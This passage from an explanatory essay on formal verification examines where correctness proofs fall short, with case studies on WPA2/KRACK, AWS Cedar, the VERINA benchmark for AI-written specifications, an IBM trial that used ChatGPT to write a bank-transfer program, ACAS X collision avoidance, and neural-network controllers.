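They then proved that two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed are enough to keep the keys secret and ensure that each side is talking to the right partner. A client must not reset the counter of a key that is already installed (the 2017 countermeasure), and it must delete the group key before it enters a power-saving mode (the 2018 one). A computer can prove most of the proof's roughly 70 intermediate steps automatically in about two hours. Nearly all of that time goes to two steps, which state that the client and the access point never repeat a counter value. This supports Green's view that the connection was the hard part.

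Cremers and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. One is that a client and an access point never run the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake in parallel. They inferred this from the wording of a standard more than 3,000 pages long, and say only that they believe it is consistent with the text. If they misread the standard, their proof is about a slightly different protocol. They also say they neither proved nor refuted that an attacker could trick a client into reinstalling a group key, which can let the attacker replay broadcast messages.

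The model does not cover mistakes in particular products. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept sending data after a client disconnected, a flaw known as Kr00k. Android 6 had a worse version of KRACK because it replaced the key with zeros when it received the repeated message. Galois warns in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* both that a specification may be too imprecise to guarantee security and that a product may not match the specification in the proof.

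### How Cedar's developers compare a model with the code

Amazon Web Services tests every day whether Cedar, its open-source language for access rules, matches its specification. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something, such as reading a document. When a user of an application tries to do something sensitive, the application sends Cedar a request. Cedar allows the request if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is.

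*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote the system twice, first as a readable model in Lean, which serves as the specification, and again as fast production code in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs about it have 5,714, and the production code has 15,693. They considered deploying the Lean version, but few programmers know Lean, and the C code that Lean generates is hard to debug. They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but the available tools could not handle enough of the language.

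Cedar's developers use differential testing to check that the two versions agree, running both on the same generated policies, data and requests and comparing the results. In 2024 each kind of test ran for six hours a day on four virtual processors, which was usually enough for millions of inputs. The total has since reached about 100 million tests a night.

The number of tests alone is a poor measure of how thorough the testing is, because most random inputs are useless. If the generator chooses policies and data independently, the policies refer to users and attributes that do not exist, and the runs test little except error handling. The developers therefore generate a description of the data first, then matching data, and then policies about that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". The developers added another generator, which reduced the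 figure to 9.7%.

By 2024 the developers had found 25 bugs through proofs and automated tests:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Attempting proofs about the Lean model | 4 |
| Comparing the Lean model with the Rust code | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

One property in the last row is that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that automated testing missed. In three cases the generator was very unlikely to produce an input that triggered the bug, in three it did not produce malformed inputs, and in three no test called the relevant function. One of the nine made the program that checks policies run forever on certain inputs. It was one of the four bugs that the developers found through proofs, because Lean requires a proof that every function finishes.

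### When the model and the code agree

In one of the disagreements that testing found, the model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. Another disagreement had no right answer. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of a text, but the model and the code counted differently. The word "café" has four visible characters, but if the accent is stored separately from the e, it has five code points (the units of the Unicode standard) and takes up six bytes. Testing revealed the disagreement but couldn't settle what users would want, so the developers discussed it and dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it would help them.

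If both versions had counted bytes, the tests would have passed and nobody would have had that discussion. The same people design the model and the code, so they can easily build the same misunderstanding into both.

The proofs do not remove this risk. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of the model, four of which concern Cedar's decisions:

- If any forbid policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
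- If no permit policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some permit policy was satisfied.
- The order of the policies makes no difference.

A program that denied every request would have all four properties, just as the empty list was "in order", because the other three concern only the selection of relevant policies, type errors and whether functions finish. The model protects the developers from this because it returns "allow" whenever a permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. Production code that denied every request would give a different answer from the model at the first permitted request. The short list of properties is therefore not enough without the longer model, and somebody has to judge whether the model is right.

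Users might disagree with Cedar's designers about how it should treat errors. Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation causes an error. If an administrator misspells an attribute name in a forbid policy, Cedar skips that policy, and a permit policy may let through a request the administrator wanted to deny. The model and the code still agree, and all the proved properties hold, because the misspelled policy was never satisfied. Cedar's validator catches such misspellings in advance, but only for users who run it with an accurate description of their data.

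*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the language's usefulness. Its designers took two example applications whose access rules already existed in another language, OpenFGA, and expressed both sets of rules in Cedar. This is a modest test, since two examples cannot represent everything users need, but differential testing cannot provide this kind of evidence.

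Cedar also has a tool that translates policies into logical formulas, so that a solver can search for a request that one set of policies allows and another does not. An administrator who has edited a policy can look at such a request and decide whether she meant to change how it is handled. She does not need to read logic to do this, but she does have to notice if the result is wrong.

### Marking specifications written by AI

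If AI models write both programs and their specifications, somebody has to check many more specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 189 programming tasks in Lean to measure how well models write programs and specifications. Each task has an English description, a correct program, a reference specification and a set of tests.

One task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. For the list (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and k = 2, the correct result is (1, 2, 4, 5). The tests include three wrong results, each of which breaks exactly one condition of the reference specification:

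| Wrong result | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 4) | The result is one item shorter than the input |
| (2, 2, 4, 5) | Items before position k stay the same |
| (1, 2, 4, 4) | Items after position k move one place forward |

If a model writes the same specification but omits one of these conditions, its version will accept the wrong result that condition was meant to exclude. Another test uses k = 5, which the precondition should exclude.

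Ye and colleagues made such tests by altering each correct example to produce at least three wrong ones, except where the answer is only yes or no. A typical task has 5 correct examples and 12 wrong ones. A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct example and too weak if it accepts a wrong one. Passing all the tests doesn't prove that a specification is right. For example, a specification that checked only the first four positions of the result would pass every test on a list of five items but miss an error further along in a longer list. Ye and colleagues therefore also try to prove that the model's specification matches the reference. They call a specification "sound and complete" if it is neither too weak nor too strong, which is a different sense of "sound" from the one used for proof tools.

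OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten general-purpose models tested. With one attempt per task, it wrote a correct program in 72.6% of cases, a sound and complete specification in 52.3%, and a valid proof in 4.9%. These figures are for 2025 models, and the one for proofs in particular is out of date, since Claude proved lean-zip's main theorem within ten days in early 2026.

Specifications may improve more slowly than proofs. When a proof is wrong, Lean reports an error and the model can try again. Ye and colleagues found that up to 64 rounds of such corrections raised the success rate for proofs to as much as 20.1%. Lean reports no error when a specification leaves something out. VERINA can detect an omission only because people had already written a reference specification, and a user who asks an AI model for a specification normally doesn't have one.

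The benchmark's tasks are also clearer than most real requests. Ye and colleagues found some of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous to base specifications on, so they rewrote them to state the purpose, inputs and outputs in detail. At least two members of the team then reviewed each task. A model that scores 52.3% on these descriptions would probably do worse on the originals.

Users without a reference can still judge examples. Most people would more easily see that (1, 2, 4, 4) is wrong than notice a missing line in a formula. An AI tool could look for an input on which two programs that both meet the specification give different results, and ask the user which result is right. For employees of the same age, the answer would show whether their order matters. But the method depends on finding the right example, since approving twenty ordinary cases does not mean the user would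 approve the unusual ones.

### A bank transfer specified and judged by one person

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, describes a trial in which a researcher at IBM specified a bank's transfer service and used ChatGPT to write the program. He did not read the code line by line. He relied on reviewing the specification, a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money, and a check of that total while the program ran. If a transfer moves an amount f from one account to another, the proof is short:

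new total = old total − f + f = old total

This property is easy to understand but rules out few mistakes. A program that ignored every request would satisfy it, and so would one that sent every payment to the wrong account. When ChatGPT rewrote the specification in Z, a formal notation, the new version did not require the paying account to belong to the user named as the payer, so it permitted a transfer out of somebody else's account. The proof could not reveal this, because the total stays the same whoever owns the money. Farchi noticed the omission when he reviewed the text and restored the missing condition.

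The proof also assumes that the two accounts are different, which the transfer rule doesn't state. Suppose an account with a balance of 100 sends 30 to itself. A program that subtracts 30 and then adds 30 to the result correctly leaves the balance at 100. But if a program calculates both new balances from the original 100, it writes 70 and then overwrites it with 130, which creates money. In Farchi's simulation, three users had two accounts each and the program picked both sides of a transfer at random, so about one transfer in six should have been from an account to itself. The check of the total never failed, so the generated program presumably either handled this case correctly or avoided it, but another program generated from the same text might do neither.

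ChatGPT also proposed a list of situations that the simulation should include before anyone trusted the check, such as transfers that fail for lack of funds and several transfers in one step. Farchi judged the list adequate, and the program's output showed every situation on it as covered. The list includes transfers between different accounts but not a transfer from an account to itself.

Farchi acknowledges the trial's limits. Nobody proved that the code matches the specification or compared the method with another. The same person wrote the specification and judged whether the program was correct, by inspecting its output. This is a serious weakness in a study of specifications, because an author who forgot a condition will probably not notice that it is missing from the results. The ownership gap doesn't contradict this, because ChatGPT had dropped a condition that Farchi had written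 himself, so he had something to compare the new version with.

### Whether adequacy can be proved

Nobody can prove that a specification fully captures what people want, because a proof connects one formal statement with another and what people want is not a formal statement. A team can write down its intentions as a second, simpler specification and prove that the first implies it, as the seL4 developers did when they proved that their detailed specification has the integrity property. Someone still has to judge whether the simpler specification captures those intentions.

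This is still progress if the simpler specification is much easier to check. Cedar's model has 1,673 lines, and few people will ever read them all. The property "If any forbid policy is satisfied, Cedar denies the request" is one sentence, and a security manager who has never seen Lean can say whether she agrees with it. Supporters of formal methods can reply to the problem of informal intent that many people can review small, general properties like this one. People can write such properties for access rules and bank transfers, where they broadly agree on what should happen, but it is much less clear that anyone could write one for "harm" by a general AI system.

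Extra reviewers help more when they overlook different things. If each reviewer misses a given gap with probability q, independently of the others, then n reviewers all miss it with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.2, two reviewers miss it 4% of the time and five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all share a blind spot because they learned the subject from the same textbooks, five reviewers are no better than one at finding gaps in it. Measuring q would settle much of this, but it is hard, because a count of the gaps that reviewers found leaves out those that everyone missed. The three specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems show that such gaps survive in published work, but not how often.

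WPA2 suggests that reviewers also need the right property to review. "The key stays secret" is short and general, and specialists had 12 years to object to it. But it describes only one component, and Wi-Fi users care about whether a stranger can read their messages. A proof that strangers can't would have had to cover the encryption, including the counter that KRACK resets. Properties of the whole system are harder to prove, as the work of Cremers and colleagues shows, but they leave fewer connections between components for a reviewer to overlook. Similarly, the bank's property, "the total never changes", describes the accounts taken together, but a customer would probably ask first that nobody else can spend her money. That property would have exposed the missing condition about ownership.

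## ACAS X: aircraft collision avoidance built on a model of air traffic

A collision-avoidance system for aircraft must never let two aircraft come too close, and few people would dispute that specification. The environment model is harder to get right, because the system has to predict what pilots will do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the present system, TCAS, after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Researchers have proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions, and radar recordings show how often pilots behave as the proof assumes.

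Both systems give the pilot short instructions called resolution advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". As Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, ACAS X gives advisories only about vertical speed, not turns. It is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

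### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X could prevent more near collisions by giving more advisories, but pilots would stop trusting a system that interrupted them constantly. Its designers therefore gave a near collision a large negative value and an advisory a small one. They then calculated a score for every possible action a in every state s of an encounter:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

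R is the immediate reward or penalty, and P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. A computer can solve the equation by working backwards from the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known. In flight, ACAS X looks up the scores for the stored states nearest to the current one, interpolates between them and picks the action with the highest score.

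Suppose that a near collision scores −1,000 points and an advisory scores −5. If the risk of a near collision is 0.2% without an advisory and 0.01% with one, giving no advisory scores −2 and giving one scores −5.1, so the system gives none. If the risk rises to 2% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the scores are −20 and −6, so the system gives the advisory. The system can choose wrongly if the probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if intruders manoeuvre more than the model predicts, so that the 0.2% risk is really 1%, giving no advisory scores −10 and is the wrong choice.

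### Learning encounters from radar

Engineers test the finished table in simulation, which requires a second model to generate realistic encounters. In the 1980s, the research organization MITRE built an early model that used data from 12 radar sites and described only vertical motion. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a later model, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from 427,367 encounters from 134 sites. "Correlated" means the two aircraft's movements may depend on each other, for example because a controller is directing both.

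The variables include the altitude band, the type of airspace, each aircraft's speed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical speed, and how closely the two pass. The model is a Bayesian network, which links each variable only to those that directly help to predict it, its "parents":

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Engineers estimate each factor by counting. If 200 of 1,000 recorded aircraft in an altitude band are climbing, the estimate for climbing in that band is about 20%. Without the network's simplification, they would need a count for every combination of variables, and most combinations would never appear in the recordings. A second network describes how speeds and turn rates change from one moment to the next. To create an encounter, the simulator draws a starting situation from the first network and then a sequence of changes from the second.

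Engineers can check such a model by fitting it to part of the recordings and comparing its predictions with the rest. This works well for ordinary quantities such as climb rates, but less well for the last seconds before a near collision, which few recordings contain. The model also covers only encounters in which controllers and the airspace structure have already failed to keep the aircraft apart, so engineers cannot use it to estimate how often that happens.

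An error in the mix of encounters can distort the result of a simulation. Suppose a system prevents 95% of near collisions with steady intruders and 50% with intruders that manoeuvre sharply. If 10% of intruders in the model manoeuvre sharply, the system fails to prevent 9.5% of near collisions in the simulation. If the true share is 30%, it fails to prevent 18.5%, almost twice as many.

Engineers have therefore refitted the model several times. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* describes an extended version based on more than 500,000 flight hours, and a separate model for traffic around airports, where flight paths depend on the airfield. A European version uses over 12 million flight hours from 2015 to 2018. Its developers changed the network and added aircraft class as a variable, which suggests that the American model did not fit European traffic well enough. They also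 had to remove the effect of TCAS advisories from their recordings. If a pilot had avoided a collision on TCAS's advice, a model fitted to her path would make the encounter look safer than it was.

### What the proof assumes

Simulation covers a finite number of encounters. Jeannin and colleagues instead wanted to prove that particular advice is safe for every encounter of a certain kind. They used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover whose students Fulton reminded to supply their own model. They wrote that model independently of the one behind the table, and its main assumptions are:

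- There are two aircraft, and each flies in a straight line when seen from above.
- The intruder's vertical speed never changes.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, normally five seconds. Until then she may accelerate up or down within a limit.
- She then accelerates in the advised direction at a quarter of g (the acceleration of gravity) or more, until she reaches the advised vertical speed. If ACAS X strengthens its advice, it allows three seconds and expects a third of g.

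For an advisory to climb, the pilot may follow any of infinitely many paths, but the lowest permitted path is the worst case if the intruder is to pass below. Let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed and h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft, all in feet and seconds. The advisory is safe if at every future time t

|r − ct| > 500 or h − p(t) < −100

where p(t) is the height that the aircraft gains, relative to the intruder, on its lowest permitted path. If the pilot reacts at once, that path is a curve followed by a straight line:

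p(t) = vt + at²/2, until she reaches the advised speed u

p(t) = ut − (u − v)²/2a, after that

Here v is her initial vertical speed, also relative to the intruder, and a is the minimum acceleration. An advisory's safe region is the set of positions that satisfy the condition. Jeannin and colleagues proved that there will be no near collision if the encounter starts in a safe region and ACAS X issues only advisories whose safe regions contain the current state, no matter how many times the system changes its advice.

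With a delay, the worst case is that the pilot first accelerates in the wrong direction, so the safe region is smaller. The same theorem allows ACAS X to issue no advisory only if some advisory would still be safe after the system's delay and the pilot's delay combined.

A condition on every future time is awkward for a computer to check billions of times. The researchers therefore wrote a second version without t, with separate inequalities for the parts of the curve, and proved that the two versions are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these two versions to test a general method for transferring safety proofs from one version of a model to another.

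The analysis also had to cover aircraft that do not meet head-on. Seen from the pilot's aircraft, the intruder follows a straight line that passes n feet away at its closest point, so it spends less time within 500 feet than it would on a line through the pilot's aircraft. The part of the line within 500 feet is 2√(500² − n²) feet long. If n is 388, this is about 631 feet, which the intruder covers in seven seconds at a closing speed of 90 ft/s.

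### An encounter in which the advice was wrong

In one of the researchers' examples, two aircraft start 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approach head-on, closing at 200 ft/s. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 ft/s, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 ft/s. The two will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds after the start.

If neither pilot does anything, the intruder's relative height falls by 58 feet every second:

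h(t) = 600 − 58t

After 17.5 seconds the intruder is 415 feet below, and the gap continues to grow. There is no near collision.

However, the ACAS X table said "do not climb". At a quarter of g, about 8 ft/s², the pilot needs 4.1 seconds to stop climbing, and she gains another 68 feet while doing so. After that only the intruder's descent changes the gap:

h(t) = 600 − 68 − 25t = 532 − 25t

After 17.5 seconds the intruder is 95 feet above her aircraft, and after 22.5 seconds it is 30 feet below. The two aircraft are within 100 feet vertically for the whole pass. An advisory to climb at 25 ft/s or more would have kept them at least 275 feet apart.

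A pilot who responded slowly and kept climbing for seven seconds before levelling off would have been safer, because the intruder would have passed at least 136 feet below her. This calculation assumes that ACAS X gives no further advice, but in practice it might have reversed the advisory in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and planned to correct it.

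### Comparing the proof with 648 billion entries

To find such cases, Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with version 13 of the table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, direction and previous advisory. The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition and some other advice would have passed.

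They first looked at about 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet given an advisory, and found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%. The system's designers told them the test was too strict. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, which meant that many of the counterexamples were false alarms.

The researchers therefore defined advice as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe. Under this test, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one, the aircraft start 1,500 feet apart and both are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending. The strongest descent it can later advise is 2,500 feet per minute, only 500 more than the pilot's current rate, which is not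 enough to escape. If it had advised a climb, the aircraft would have missed each other.

These counts don't measure accident rates, because the check gives every stored state the same weight, although some almost never occur in real traffic. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a counterexample need not be dangerous. The most useful result of the comparison is probably the short test encounters, based on the safeable counterexamples, that the researchers gave ACAS X's designers.

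The check could also have missed problems, because it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and covered the stored states but not the interpolated scores between them. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advice met the safeable condition. The number was highest with the longest delay and the largest acceleration, so an engineer who assumes less about pilots can prove fewer situations safe.

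The assumption that the intruder holds its course is also strong. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes it by treating the encounter as a game. One player follows ACAS X's advice, while the other makes independent decisions and may interfere with the first player's escape, perhaps out of confusion. A proof must then show that there is advice that works against every move the intruder is allowed to make.

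### How pilots respond to advisories

The European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL has tested the assumption about pilots almost exactly as it appears in the proof, though for TCAS rather than ACAS X. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours. The recordings contained 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The required speed was missing for 144 of these, which left 1,032 to assess.

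The researchers first compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order with the speed that industry guidance requires. This test is strict. A pilot flying level who is ordered to descend at 1,500 feet per minute needs 3.1 seconds at a quarter of g to reach that speed. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, as the standard pilot model allows, the aircraft reaches it after 8.1 seconds, just too late. The researchers therefore added a second method that allows for this delay and acceleration.

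| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | With allowance for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the pilots whom the strict method classed as going the wrong way were slow to level off. They had been climbing or descending fast when TCAS told them to level off, and they had not yet finished.

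The second column is the better test of the proof because the basic theorem sets only a minimum for the pilot's acceleration and speed, so an excessive response also satisfies it. By that measure, the assumption held in about 59% of cases. Giving pilots 12 seconds did not raise the share who followed advisories. Pilots followed over 60% of advisories to level off, but only 34% of those to descend and 30% of those to climb. Airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business pilots 40%.

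Radar updates the tracks only every four seconds, so the timings are approximate, but an error of a few seconds would hardly explain why pilots did not properly follow 70% of climb advisories. The study did not examine why this happened. In the United States, a crew may decline an advisory if they think following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it. Given the second exception, one would expect more non-compliance at low altitude, where pilots can see each other more easily, but Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to follow climb and descend advisories at high altitude too.

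A pilot who does not respond as assumed loses the theorem's guarantee, but she may still be safe. TCAS often tells an aircraft to level off when its pilot was about to do so anyway, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Where the advice was to climb or descend, the recordings suggest that compliance matters:

| Response (strict method) | Average vertical gap, climb advisories | Average vertical gap, descend advisories |
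|---|---|---|
| Followed | 643 ft (1 case) | 407 ft (4 cases) |
| Too weak | 331 ft (11 cases) | 295 ft (12 cases) |
| Opposite | 268 ft (8 cases) | 60 ft (2 cases) |

The trend is as expected, but the numbers are tiny. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL itself calls the study "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses reduce safety.

The safeable theorem has a bigger problem, because it relies on later advice to correct doubtful earlier advice. The recordings contain 29 cases in which a second advisory told pilots to climb or descend, sometimes reversing the first. By the strict method, pilots followed nine of these second advisories. The sample is again small, but it gives little support to the assumption that pilots will respond faster and more strongly to corrections than to the first advice.

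The same data can help check the assumptions about the intruder. In 172 of the 1,084 encounters (16%), the intruder also received a TCAS advisory to change or limit its vertical speed. This usually helps, because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advice. It can also go wrong, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, when an air traffic controller's instructions conflicted with TCAS. None of the encounters involved more than two aircraft, but by the 3/p rule, the true rate of such encounters could still be as high as about one in 360.

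### Neural networks in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right, weakly or strongly, or doing nothing. Its table took up about 2 GB, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about 3 MB. This added the assumption that the networks' advice is as good as the table's. A network only approximates the table, so it could be wrong in situations where nobody tests it.

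Katz, Barrett and colleagues addressed this in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 simple units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Checking every combination of these two cases separately would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ checks. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it finds no input that violates a property, the property holds for every input in the specified range, apart from the floating-point errors described earlier.

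The researchers tested ten properties. One is that the network does not advise that the way is clear when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, which they proved for 42 of the networks. They also found inputs that violated other properties, including one about how the advice should change after a weak left turn.

These properties concern one decision at a time, but avoiding a collision takes many. A network could always advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but alternate between left and right every second. It would have the property that Katz and colleagues proved, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight on. To rule this out, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft and how each piece of advice changes the network's next input.

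In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions under assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant and exact compliance, and an intruder that flies straight. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any safe starting cell could lead there. When the proof failed, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which the original networks allowed a collision. The networks could therefore satisfy many of the 2017 properties and still fail to prevent collisions. The result applies to an early prototype and doesn't show that the original table or later versions have the same fault.

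In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turned a safe region, of the kind that Jeannin and colleagues derived, into a property that a network must satisfy for every input. The theorem about the region already covers the aircraft's motion, so proving that the network has this property is enough to rule out near collisions for an unlimited time. For networks that give vertical advice, they proved some scenarios safe and mapped the regions in which others were unsafe. The guarantee still depends on the theorem's assumptions about pilots and intruder aircraft.

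### Monitoring in service

When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send a copy to radar stations on the ground. European organizations use these messages to monitor TCAS continuously. For example, EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9* combined data from 13 radar stations with about 10,000 reports from more than 200 airlines. *Traffic Alert And Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (Drozdowski, 2021) gives radar-based performance figures for use in safety studies. Airlines can also use flight data to check their own crews, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives guidance on doing so.

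This monitoring has found violations of a basic, unstated assumption of the proof, that the equipment is switched on. Michalski and Drozdowski found a small number of aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that alerts the pilot to other traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it. Unlike the runtime monitor on the cart, these checks take place after the flight, so they can improve training and the next version of the system but cannot warn the crew concerned. Counting advisories also misses encounters in which the system gave none.

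### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, over the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blames failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

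The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued no resolution advisory because TCAS withholds them at low altitude, as AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains. TCAS also has a milder alert, the traffic advisory, which tells the crew that another aircraft is nearby. The FAA guidance that the airline had adopted told crews to look for the traffic but prohibited them from manoeuvring on that alert alone, according to NTSB (2026). The controller had not warned the jet's crew about the helicopter, and they could not hear its radio messages because it was on a different frequency.

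The helicopter had no integrated traffic alert system. Its crew were using night-vision goggles and flying above the permitted altitude for their route. They believed they had the jet in sight, but a blocked transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

No proof about the safety of resolution advisories covers this accident, because the system issued none. In the model of Jeannin and colleagues, the system may withhold advice only while safe advice will still be available later. A rule that withholds all advice below a certain altitude breaks that condition. Designers have reasons for such a rule, since a sudden manoeuvre near the ground is itself dangerous and aircraft near an airport are often close together. But it means the crew must rely on controllers and their own eyes in some of the most crowded airspace.

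NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) also examines whether newer systems would have helped. In simulations, equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters that is still in development, reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 50%, with no change to the altitudes at which the jet's TCAS withholds advice. Niles writes in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the jet's crew had about one second to react and that ACAS Xr would have given them about eight.

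The pilot in the standard model reacts within five seconds, so eight seconds would give her time to respond but leave only three to manoeuvre. At a quarter of g, she could change her height by about 36 feet in that time. The crews in EUROCONTROL's recordings were often slower to react. The simulated reduction in risk also depends on how the simulation represents pilots and traffic. The board recommended action on ACAS Xr to both the FAA and RTCA, a body that develops aviation standards. The FAA has meanwhile permanently closed the helicopter route. The closure separates the traffic without relying on anyone to respond to an alert.

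## Learned perception: monitoring a proof's assumptions during operation

The proofs about ACAS X take the positions and speeds of both aircraft as known. A vehicle that steers by camera has to estimate such quantities from images, usually with a neural network. To prove the whole vehicle safe, an engineer would need a model of how each scene becomes an image and how the network turns each image into an estimate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes building a precise model of this kind as difficult or even impossible. Changes in the light alter the image unpredictably. The network may have millions of parameters, and it has no specification, because its developers trained it on labelled examples instead of writing down what it should do.

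An engineer can avoid modelling the camera and the network by assuming a limit on their errors, for example that the estimated distance to an obstacle is never wrong by more than half a metre. The proof then covers any camera and network that stay within the limit, and a runtime monitor checks for signs that they have exceeded it.

### A racing car with a laser scanner

Some sensors are simple enough to model. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small racing car that drives along hallways and measures distances with a laser scanner. If a wall is 2 metres away, a ray at 60 degrees to the perpendicular should travel 2/cos 60° = 4 metres before hitting it. The researchers modelled the scanner with such formulas and trained neural networks to steer the car from the scanner's readings. They then used a tool called Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at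 least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

Even this was close to the tool's limit. A ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is, and the tool has to follow both cases, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rays. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. It verified seven of twelve networks that used 21 rays.

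The researchers then drove the car ten times with each of the twelve networks, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. The real hallway had reflective surfaces, which the model left out. When such a surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers empty space in that direction. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later paper about the same car, describes the result as apparent gaps in the surroundings. The researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces for one set of runs and left them uncovered for another.

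| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the uncovered hallway, although the proofs about them were correct. The other five verified networks crashed in 5 of their 50 runs. The training method predicted crashes better than verification did. In that hallway, the six networks trained with an algorithm called TD3 had 54 safe runs out of 60, and the six trained with another algorithm, DDPG, had 22 out of 60.

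Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces are covered, but the unverified networks did just as well there. This is possible because a tool's failure to verify a network does not show that the network is unsafe. The counts support a weaker claim, that the model describes the covered hallway fairly well.

Once they knew about the fault, the researchers reproduced it in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. The four networks they tested this way drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real track, the same networks had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. However, the researchers could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

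### Checking each step against the model

A monitor can detect a problem without identifying its cause. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to turn a proved model of motion into a monitor that checks whether the model allows each change between two measurements.

Suppose the cart from the first section measures its position x and speed v every T seconds, and the proof assumes that full braking takes between 2 and 3 m/s off its speed every second. Let x⁺ and v⁺ be the next measurements. While the cart is braking, a step fits the model if there is a rate b between 2 and 3 for which

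v⁺ = v − bT and x⁺ = x + vT − bT²/2

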